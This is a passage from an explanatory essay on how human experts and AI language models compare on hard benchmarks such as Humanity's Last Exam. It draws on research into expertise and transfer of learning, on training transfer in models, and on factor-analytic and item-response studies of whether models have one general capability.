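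How researchers choose questions can also raise the human score. *Humanity's First Exam* dropped the 64 tasks that fewer than three people had solved, and later cut the rest to 136. On these, the same people's accuracy was 90.8%, about ten points higher than on the full set. Luck alone can produce much of such a rise, though some of the dropped tasks were no doubt harder.

Suppose that four people try each task, each with an 80% chance of solving it, and that a task is kept only if at least three of them solve it. The chance that all four solve a given task is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the chance that exactly three do is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, which is also 41%. Half of the kept tasks therefore have a score of 100% and half a score of 75%, for an average of 87.5%, although a new group of people would still score 80% on the kept tasks.

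The experts whose correct answers qualified questions for GPQA Diamond have a perfect score on it by design. HLE's model check has the opposite effect, lowering the scores of the models that took part in it. A fair score on either exam has to come from people or models that had no part in choosing the questions.

Motivation also affects scores. Most of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave the novices little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to spend a fourth hour on a question they found hopeless.

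A random sample of 300 of HLE's 2,500 questions would be enough for a good human baseline. If specialists scored 85% on it, the margin of error would be about four points. At four hours per question and $100 an hour, this would cost at most $120,000, less than a quarter of what the organisers set aside for prizes. Finding the specialists would be harder. Only a handful of people, including the person who wrote it, may be able to answer the hummingbird question without looking it up.

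### Is it fair to compare one model with one person?

People who need help usually ask one person or one model, which is a good reason to compare the two directly. Someone with a legal question and a medical one benefits from a model that knows both subjects. If the model knows more than any individual across a hundred subjects, that is a real advantage, and how the model acquired it doesn't matter much to the user.

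The case against is that a person has time to master perhaps one or two fields, and societies get breadth by having different people master different ones. A language model has trained on the writings of specialists in all of them. In breadth it resembles the group of a hundred experts more than any one member, so beating one member at everything is not much of an achievement. Specialists also usually look things up and ask colleagues, so a test that forbids both may understate what they can do in their jobs.

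Identical rules don't always make the comparison fair either. A four-hour limit can stop a person halfway through a calculation, while a model may write pages of reasoning in minutes. Researchers sometimes also set different time limits for the groups they compare. On other tests in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the experts had far less time per question than the novices whose scores appear next to theirs.

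HLE's model check also favours people over the models of 2024, because it screened out questions that those models could answer, and the organisers had no similar rule for questions that people could answer. Comparing o1's 8.0% with an expert's 9% would therefore be unfair to o1.

Comparing a model with one person on HLE is fair enough but no longer very informative, because the best models almost certainly score well above every individual on the exam as a whole. A hospital considering a model for difficult diagnoses needs to know how it compares with specialists in the relevant branch of medicine. The total score can't show that, even when the comparison is with a whole group of experts. Suppose specialists score 85% in every field, while a model scores 98% in mathematics and 77% in everything else. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so the model's total is 85.6%, slightly above the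 specialists', even though they beat it by eight points in every other field.

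## Why does expertise in one field carry so little into another?

An expert who does well on the HLE questions in their own speciality would probably get very few of the others right. Much of expertise is knowledge of patterns and facts that are of little use outside one field. General ability helps a person acquire such knowledge faster in any subject, but it still takes years. Some skills, such as statistical reasoning, do carry over.

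### What chess masters remember

Chess is useful for studying expertise because ratings measure each player's strength fairly precisely. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or fewer, but spend less time on bad ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied what a master sees in five seconds of looking at a board. They tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner on positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and on boards with the pieces placed at random. The table shows how many pieces each player placed correctly on the first attempt.

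| Player | Real positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 |
| Club player | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 |

The figures for random positions are approximate because Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, estimated them from a graph.

Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A better memory in general would have helped him on both kinds of board. People can hold only a few items in short-term memory, but one item can stand for a whole pattern they already know. A player with room for five chunks of four or five pieces each can remember 20 to 25 pieces.

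To find the chunks, Chase and Simon filmed the players and counted successive pieces placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 belonged to three common types: chains of pawns, the usual defensive arrangements around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

One result didn't fit the theory. The master's chunks were larger than the beginner's, as expected, but he also recalled more of them, about eight to the beginner's five. If short-term memory has a fixed number of slots, both players should have recalled the same number of chunks. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might combine chunks into larger structures, or fill gaps from his knowledge of typical positions.

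He did not rely on remembering particular games. In a further test with nine positions from a puzzle book, he recognised four, but he recalled 83% of the pieces in those and 79% in the others.

Three players are too few to show whether masters have any advantage on random boards. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the probability of this happening in at least 12 would be

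(13 + 1) / 2¹³ = 14 / 8,192 ≈ 0.17%

The one exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment. But the advantage on random boards is small. Players rated 400 points higher, which is a large gap in strength, recalled only about one more piece there, compared with about five more on real boards.

Gobet and Simon think chess masters know so many patterns that a few turn up on a random board by chance, and their computer simulations support this. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes another common explanation of experts' memory, that they recognise a position as a whole, for instance as a variation of the Italian opening. This may well help them remember positions from real games, but a random board has no opening to recognise.

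A chess master knows some 50,000 chunks, by a common estimate. Simon and Chase proposed that reaching a high level takes about 10,000 hours, or ten years, of intense practice. Researchers have found the same link between skill and memory for meaningful material in bridge, electronics, computer programming and basketball. Radiologists presumably build up a similar store of patterns for reading X-rays, but that store would not help them play chess.

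### Does practice improve anything else?

Teachers have long hoped that school exercises would train general powers such as attention and accuracy. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this by having participants practise marking certain words on printed pages, such as every verb or every word containing both *e* and *s*. Participants took tests with other kinds of words before and after the practice.

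One participant practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes. The time needed to mark verbs fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and errors fell from 22 to 11. The time needed to mark other parts of speech fell only from 2,556 to 2,455 seconds, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Another participant practised for 90 minutes and then made fewer errors on other parts of speech, but was only about 3% faster.

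Even these small gains in speed may not come from the practice. Eight people who took three of the tests twice, with no training in between, were 5% to 14% faster the second time.

Some of the practice did carry over. People who had practised on *e* and *s* improved most in accuracy on words with *s* and *p* or with *e* and *r*, when the pages had the same style as in training. Thorndike and Woodworth explained this by "identical elements", meaning that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share parts, such as looking for the letter *s*. They called their experiments rough and warned against taking individual records too seriously, so the rise from 15 errors to 50 doesn't prove that practice does harm.

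Later researchers have run much larger experiments on whether chess lessons, music lessons or memory exercises make people better at other things. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed meta-analyses that combined the results of many such experiments. Memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks. The average benefits for more distant skills, such as mathematics or general reasoning, were small, and shrank to almost nothing when the comparison group had also done a new and engaging activity. Children who start chess lessons may do better at school for a while because of the extra attention, or because they and their teachers expect improvement.

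The reviews that Gobet and Simon cited in 1996 found no link between chess skill and general ability. Later research found that stronger players tend to have slightly higher general ability than weaker ones, but this could easily be because able people are more likely to take up chess and keep at it.

### Why people miss a useful analogy

People can also fail to use helpful knowledge because they don't notice that it applies. Gick and Holyoak (1980) showed this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. The doctor can solve the problem by aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they reach full strength only where they meet.

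Some participants first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that would explode under a large force. He splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. Others read a version in which he splits the army the same way to put on a parade.

| What participants received | Share who found the solution |
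|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| Parade story, with a hint to use it | 49% |
| Fortress story, with a hint to use it | 76% |
| Fortress story and two others, with a hint that one might help | 92% |
| Fortress story and two others, no hint | 20% |

The last two groups had memorised the three stories in what seemed to be a separate experiment, and both remembered the fortress story about equally well. Nearly everyone with the hint could use that story. Without the hint, three people found the solution, and judging from their comments, only one of them seems to have used the story. The groups had only 12 and 15 members, but the difference between them is far too large to be due to chance.

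In another experiment, the participants had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 22 who thought of splitting the army, only nine went on to split the rays, although everyone had been told to use the first problem if they could.

Transfer is more common between problems that look alike. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and programming often use worked examples from the same subject as guides, but people use analogies unprompted much less often when the subjects differ and the problems look different on the surface. Reading several examples can help. Needham and Begg (1991) describe an experiment in which people who had read two similar stories solved the tumour problem without a hint. This effect disappeared when other researchers had a new experimenter present the problem in a different typeface and ink.

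The participants were mostly students who had only just learned the idea, and an expert might recognise it more readily. But exam questions rarely include a hint. An engineer who understands flow in pipes may not realise that a question about blood vessels has the same solution, especially if it uses unfamiliar medical terms.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

These results are compatible with Spearman's finding that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, because Spearman compared different people, while studies of transfer look at how learning changes the same person. If some pupils learn everything faster than others, marks in Classics and mathematics will correlate, even if learning Latin verbs doesn't improve anyone's algebra.

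In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed two kinds of general intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems, such as finding the rule behind an unfamiliar series of shapes. Crystallised intelligence is what a person has gained from past learning, such as vocabulary or arithmetic. Cattell held that people use their fluid intelligence to acquire crystallised intelligence, and that what they acquire also depends on their schooling, interests and time.

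Time spent studying a field can matter much more than the ability to learn it quickly. Suppose one person learns anatomy 50% faster than another but has studied it for 200 hours, while the slower learner has studied it for 2,000. The faster learner has covered what the slower one would cover in 300 hours, which is 15% of what the slower one knows.

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman argued that ordinary intelligence tests miss most of what adults know, because they cover knowledge that nearly everyone in a society has had a chance to learn. An engineer's knowledge of circuits or a lawyer's knowledge of contracts hardly affects the score. Around 2000, he and his colleagues tested adults on their knowledge of many fields, from chemistry and electronics to law and art, and also measured their abilities, interests and personality.

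Crystallised ability generally predicted how much people knew better than fluid ability did. Interests also helped predict which fields they knew well. Middle-aged adults knew more than younger ones in many of the fields, although fluid ability tends to decline with age. These studies measured people at one point in time, so they can't show how much interest leads to knowledge and how much knowledge leads to interest. But the results fit Cattell's idea that ability affects how quickly people learn, while their interests and circumstances largely determine what they learn.

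### Why specialists keep getting narrower

A person has only so many years to learn, while the amount to know in most fields keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge, and his paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin to do that, and he may have been the only person in the world who could.

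Jones looked for signs of this burden in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999:

- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. It rose in all 36 technological categories.
- The average age at a first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next.

The figures for team size are the most reliable. Patents don't give dates of birth, so Jones looked inventors up on a public website and found a unique match for about 56,000 of the 224,000 he searched for, who were not a random sample of all inventors. For the trend in age, he also limited the sample to people whose first patent in the data came between the ages of 25 and 35 and after 1985, because older patents were missing. The trend in field-switching covers only patents up to 1993 and inventors who applied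 for their next patent within three years.

Each trend could have other causes. For example, teams may have grown because it became cheaper to work with people far away. Jones's argument depends more on the trends occurring together. If people study for longer while the amount to learn stays the same, they should end up with broader knowledge. Inventors seem to have started later and become more specialized at the same time, which makes sense if the amount to learn in their fields grew faster than the time they spent studying.

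In his model, the cost of an inventor's education depends on

amount learned = *b* × *D*

where *D* is the depth of knowledge in a field and *b* is the share of it that the inventor covers. If inventors learn 10% more while the field grows by 50%, the share they cover falls to 1.1/1.5, or 73% of what it was. An inventor who covers half of what a project requires needs one partner, and an inventor who covers a quarter needs three.

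Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices, yet the average age at a first patent was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones argues that people avoid fields where long training isn't worth it, until the expected rewards and the time spent on education are about equal everywhere. Inventors in fields with more to learn then acquire about as much knowledge as others, but it covers a smaller part of their field.

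Scientists who move to a new field may also do less influential work there. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) reviews a study which found that the impact of research declines as scientists move further from their earlier work. The anonymous reviewer praises the data but suggests that other factors, such as changes in what journals prefer, could explain part of the decline.

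If Jones is right, an exam at the limits of specialist knowledge gets harder for any one person each decade, even if people stay just as able. A similar exam in 1900 would probably have needed far fewer contributors than HLE did.

### Skills that do carry over

Statistics may be the best-documented exception. In the 1980s, Richard Nisbett and colleagues taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are usually a better guide than small ones. Even a short lesson improved their reasoning about everyday problems, including kinds the lesson had not covered.

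In one experiment, interviewers phoned students on a statistics course at home and pretended to be doing a survey about sport. Some questions were about baseball players who start out brilliantly and then do less well. Many people look for a cause, such as overconfidence or pressure from the press. Students near the end of the course were more likely than those at the start to point out that a short run of games is a small sample, in which a good player can easily be lucky.

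Nisbett's group also found that two years of graduate training in psychology or medicine improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems, but two years of chemistry did not. Psychologists and doctors constantly have to draw conclusions from people who differ from one another, while chemists, who are presumably no less able, can often repeat an experiment under nearly identical conditions.

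Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements can also explain this result. A small sample is unreliable for the same reason in medicine, baseball and opinion polls, so someone who has learned the principle can use it in all three. Statistics courses also help by naming the principle and illustrating it with many different examples, while Gick and Holyoak's participants had usually read only one relevant story.

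Mathematics probably carries over for similar reasons. The same equation can describe a cooling cup of coffee and the decay of a radioactive substance, so a person who can solve it in one case can solve it in the other. They still have to recognise that it applies, which may take some knowledge of physics.

### What an able outsider could learn quickly

An outsider can most easily answer HLE questions that depend on a few definitions and careful reasoning. A physics graduate who had never studied graph theory could probably learn what "connected", "regular" and "bipartite" mean in an hour, then solve the question about the two moving tokens. A historian of similar ability might need much longer, because the question also requires some practice in mathematical argument.

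A single fact, such as the number of tendons attached to the hummingbird's bone, takes seconds to memorise. But nobody can know in advance which of the many thousands of facts in anatomy will be on an exam, so preparing for it means learning a large part of the subject. Searching the web during the exam helps with some questions, but in GPQA, skilled people from other fields did much worse than experts even with plenty of time to search.

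Questions in advanced mathematics or theoretical physics can take years to prepare for, because each concept depends on several others. An outsider who looks up one unfamiliar term may find three more in its definition. Questions that require recognising visual patterns, such as signs of disease in a scan, also take long practice, because reading a description of a pattern teaches much less than seeing hundreds of examples.

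A rough calculation shows why no one could reach a specialist's level in every subject on the exam. Suppose a specialist needs 10,000 hours to reach a high level, as Simon and Chase estimated for chess, and an exceptionally able outsider needs half as long. At 2,000 hours a year, one subject would take the outsider two and a half years, and a hundred subjects would take 250. Even if overlap between subjects halved the total, 125 years is far longer than a working life.

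An outsider with one year to prepare would probably do best to spend most of it on mathematics, which is HLE's largest subject and also helps with physics, computer science and engineering. Dividing the year equally among all the subjects would leave less than four days for each.

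## Do models have one general ability or many separate ones?

Human experts specialize because they don't have time to master many subjects. This limit mostly doesn't apply to language models, because developers train them on all of HLE's subjects at once. Models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others too. This could be because every task draws on one general ability, or because developers improve many separate abilities at the same time. The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right, since training a model to solve mathematics problems also helps it with science and code but seems to add little factual knowledge.

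### How uneven are models across subjects?

The table compares the best and worst areas of several models with those of the invented expert from the discussion of human scores. The MMLU figures are averages over 33 models from *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026). The olympiad figures come from *ScienceArena* (2026), which tested models on recent science competitions for school students.

| Who took which test | Best area | Worst area |
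|---|---|---|
| o1 on HLE | Biology and medicine, 10.4% | Engineering, 6.3% |
| o3-mini on HLE (text only) | Mathematics, 18.6% | Humanities and social science, 5.2% |
| Average of 33 models on MMLU | Humanities, 92% | Applied subjects, 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on science olympiads | Biology, 95% | Chemistry, 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond | Reasoning, 78% | Knowledge, 58% |
| Invented expert on HLE | Own speciality, 85% | Unrelated fields, 5% |

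All the models have much more even scores than the expert, whose best score is 17 times the worst. On MMLU, models also differed far more than subjects did. The weakest of the 33 models got 39% of the questions right, and the two best got 95%.

o1's scores in the eight HLE categories differ so little that chance could explain the differences. HLE probably understates how much o1's ability varied between subjects, because the organisers removed questions that o1 could answer, which would have lowered its scores most in its strongest subjects. The organisers did not use o3-mini to filter questions, and its scores clearly differ between categories.

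The olympiads allow a comparison with the best human competitors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, slightly more than the best student. Models also beat the human winner in biology, but they were well behind in chemistry on the problems with the hardest molecular structures. The same model competed in all three subjects, which normally have different human winners. Less capable models can be more uneven across subjects. DeepSeek V4 Flash did surprisingly well on the US chemistry olympiad despite weaker results in physics.

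The leading models are all broadly capable, but each has its own strengths. Scores in different subjects are hard to compare directly, because the questions in one may be harder or have more errors in the answer key. Comparing models with each other on the same questions largely avoids this problem. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked models on nine tests, and six different models came first on at least one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest score on a coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond, 31 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6 Astra by 11 points on a set of research-level physics problems.

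### Does training in mathematics carry over?

Thorndike and Woodworth gave people practice on one task and then tested them on others. Researchers can do the same with a model and compare it with an exact copy saved before the practice.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from Alibaba, only on mathematics problems and compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a larger model produced worked solutions, the researchers kept those with the right final answer, and the small model learned to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the small model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when its final answer was right.

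The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind. "Other reasoning" covers science, coding, planning and medical questions. "Other language tasks" includes conversation and following instructions.

| Kind of test | Before training | After fine-tuning on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
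| Other language tasks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.)

Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but only fine-tuning made it much worse at other tasks. Fine-tuning lowered its score for following instructions from 69% to 42%, and its score for recognising false statements from 36% to 2%.

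To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

transferability = (average relative gain elsewhere / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

A relative gain is the rise in a score divided by the original score. The figures for reinforcement learning were 79.6 for other reasoning and 29.3 for other language tasks, but these may overstate transfer because both depend heavily on tests where the original model scored very low. Most of the first figure comes from one planning test, on which the model's score rose from 11% to 65%. All the trained versions scored between 65% and 69% on that test, even those that got worse at coding, so the original model may simply have failed to give its answers in the right format. The figure for other reasoning falls to about 15 without the planning test, and the figure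 for other language tasks falls to about 5 without one conversation test.

After reinforcement learning, the model's scores rose by 15 percentage points on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and 11 on coding, but by less than three on medical exam questions. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to work through problems more carefully, which helps in physics or programming but can't supply a missing medical fact.

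Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 reasoning models from other developers. Those trained with reinforcement learning nearly always transferred better, whatever their size. The researchers think reinforcement learning disturbs less of what a model already knows. On mathematics problems, it changed the model's internal activity less than half as much as fine-tuning did. On other language tasks, though, the two methods changed internal activity by almost the same amount, 37 and 38 on the researchers' scale. Accuracy on those tasks was still 53% with one method and 21% with the other, so the size of the change can't fully explain the difference.

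The experiment used one small model in 2025, and leading developers now train on many kinds of task together. It is still useful because the researchers changed only the training, which rules out most other explanations for the differences.

### Do specialised models still beat general ones?

The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Large language models later overtook many specialised language systems after training mostly to predict the next word of ordinary web text. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3, describes a market dominated by models that at least try to do everything. It gives two exceptions, both for programmers, which are OpenAI's Codex models and Tab, a part of Cursor's code editor.

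General-purpose models also rank first on all nine tests from Artificial Analysis, which include coding, office work and scientific research. This is only moderate evidence against specialised models, because a general ranking may leave out a good model that does one job. A specialised model that isn't the best can also be worth having if it is much cheaper to run.

A fair comparison would give two teams the same starting model and budget, and let one train its model for a single field. That team's model would probably do better in the field. The results of Huan and colleagues suggest that how much its other abilities declined would depend heavily on how the team trained it.

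### How factor analysis works

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of dimensions behind many test scores. Suppose they test a large group of models in four subjects and find these correlations:

| | Biology | Law | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Law** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Mathematics** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Coding** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

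A closely related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In this symmetrical table, the best sum gives every subject the same weight, and its size is the total of any row:

1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.1

Each subject contributes one unit of variation, so the total is 4, and this first component explains 3.1/4, or 78%. The next component contrasts biology and law with mathematics and coding:

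1 + 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.7

The second component explains another 18% of the variance, and two tiny components account for the rest. The first component shows that some models are better than others at everything. The second shows that models of equal overall strength differ in whether they are better at the two knowledge-heavy subjects or the two technical ones. A first component of 78% is therefore compatible with separate groups of abilities.

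Factor analysis proper differs in that it first separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test, and explains only the shared part. With either method, researchers often run the same analysis on random numbers and keep only the dimensions larger than chance would produce.

Spearman invented the method to study people, but applying it to models doesn't assume that they think like people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy mathematical rather than cognitive.

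### What researchers found when they applied it to models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which is skill at predicting the next word. Together these explained 82% of the variation in scores. The factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie all three. The three-factor description fitted the data rather poorly, which is common with so few models. Most of the models were from GPT-3's generation.

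In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. They found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation and one smaller factor for reading and knowledge. They had expected four groups of abilities under the general factor. They suggested the term "artificial general achievement", since the tests seemed to measure what models had learned more than how well they could reason about something new.

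More recent studies also find one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor behind ten popular benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one dimension explained almost 70% of the variation, and two more were larger than chance would produce. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer collected the published scores of major models released since 2019. Nineteen of those models had results on all five of his main benchmarks.

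| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about 50% by the first component |

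The percentages depend on which tests the researchers included. Krakauer's five tests are all text problems in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Epoch AI's collection also includes tests of video understanding, computer use and games, and its general dimension explains much less. The two analyses differ in other ways, such as how they treat missing scores, but a wider range of tests should make separate abilities easier to detect.

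When Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, with an average of −0.24. He treats this as a sign of specialisation that the general factor had hidden, but most of the effect follows from the arithmetic. The first component gives the five tests almost equal weight, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on another, and the average correlation has to be close to −1/4, whatever the models are like.

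The pairs of tests that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic correlated with short programming tasks at 0.53. Krakauer interprets the first pair as tests of reasoning and the second as tests of carrying out routine procedures. With only 19 models, this interpretation is little more than a reasonable guess.

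Epoch AI also found a second dimension. Models high on it were good at using computers to complete tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 was at the bottom. The dimension was barely larger than chance would produce, but it fits Anthropic's commercial emphasis on coding.

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) provide the most direct evidence for HLE in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They tested 29 models on the text-only multiple-choice questions. If chemistry were a separate ability, a model that did better than expected on one chemistry question should tend to do better than expected on others. They found almost no such effect. HLE's eight subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main components.

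The study may have found no separate abilities only because its sample of 29 models was too small. Sharma and colleagues checked this by simulating 29 models with clearly distinct abilities, and their method detected those abilities. It could still have missed small differences, and the real models' rankings varied between subjects somewhat more than would be expected if they had a single ability. Multiple-choice questions also make up only about a quarter of the exam.

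Academic subjects may be the wrong way to divide up what models can do. Universities separate chemistry and physics partly because one person can't learn everything. Models are trained on textbooks from both fields, and differ more clearly in how well they recall rare facts, work through long arguments or use a computer.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index compares models

Most models have taken only some of the available tests, and an old model's 80% on an easy test may reflect less ability than a new model's 50% on a hard one. Item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams, offers a way around this. Its basic formula is

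P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P(correct) is the probability of a right answer, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly the probability rises as ability increases.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so that P becomes the expected score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model with an ability of 150 should score

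1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × (150 − 145.4))) = 1 / (1 + 0.69) ≈ 59%

ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, 0.21, and the same model should score 72% on it. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates these two models better, but it is less useful for comparing models far above its difficulty, which all score close to 100%, or far below it, which all score close to 0%.

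The formula can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scored 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. For the formula to give both scores, the hard test must be about 20 points more difficult, say 150 against 130. An older model that took only the easy test and scored 80% would then have an ability of about 144. A newer model that took only the hard test and scored 50% would have an ability of 150, about six points higher than the older model's despite its lower score.

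The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to them. A score has no meaning on its own, but a ten-point gap should represent the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale.

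The formula has only one θ for each model, so the index assumes a single general capability and can't by itself show that one exists. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false and say they chose it for simplicity. How well the single number predicts actual scores can count as evidence. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Its errors also followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

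Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for particular fields. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), also from Epoch AI, found that most generations of Claude were better at software than their general index suggested. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics indexes of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general indexes.

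The separate indexes can't show which field is advancing fastest, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace. The cybersecurity index required 34 extra benchmarks because the general index contained almost none for that field. A "general" index covers only the kinds of task that have benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may score low on it despite being excellent in its specialty.

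### Could shared resources explain the common factor?

A large budget pays for more computing power, better data and more researchers, all of which can improve many abilities at once. Suppose a model's score on each of five tests depends on its developer's budget and on a skill specific to that test, and that no skill helps with any other test. If budgets account for 80% of the variation in each score, any two tests will correlate at 0.8. The first component will explain

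(1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 84%

This exceeds what a single factor explained in most of the studies above, even though the five skills in the example are unrelated.

Real models differ enormously in resources. Burnell and colleagues found that model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and at 0.51 with reasoning. Kearns found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for size, but reports that size explained only about 25% of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data. Size is a crude measure of resources, since a small recent model may have had much better training data than a large old one.

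Time has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release dates alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on Krakauer's five benchmarks. Psychologists would face the same problem if they gave an intelligence test to a mix of five-year-olds and adults. The adults would do better on every part, which would make the general factor look very large. Psychologists avoid this by comparing people of the same age.

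Krakauer made a similar correction by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which is still more than the 40% to 60% he gives as typical for people. The correction doesn't settle whether models have one general ability, because companies with very different budgets can release models at the same time.

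If budgets matter this much, the general factor should shrink when researchers compare only models with similar budgets. In the example above, if budgets account for only half of the variation in each score, the correlations fall to 0.5 and the first component to 60%. Krakauer found a drop of about this size on a set of four benchmarks, where the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released from September 2024. He attributes the drop to new models that specialise in reasoning. Similar budgets could also have caused it, as could scores so close to 100% that little variation was left. The later group had only four models, so the drop may also be due to chance.

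Overlapping training data, like overlapping budgets, could make scores in different subjects rise together. Most developers collect text from the same websites, and a model trained on more of that text will answer more questions correctly in both law and chemistry. This would happen even if legal and chemical knowledge had no connection inside the model.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six areas and found one factor that explained 81.5% of the variation. After the researchers adjusted for differences in reasoning about new problems, the factor still explained 76.8%. The remaining factor could be a general creative ability separate from reasoning, but it could also reflect differences in model size or training data.

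There are two good replies to the argument from resources. One is that early developers spent their budgets on training models to predict text, and scores rose on many tasks that nobody had specifically prepared the models for. If spending on one kind of training improves performance on so many tasks, it is probably improving a general ability.

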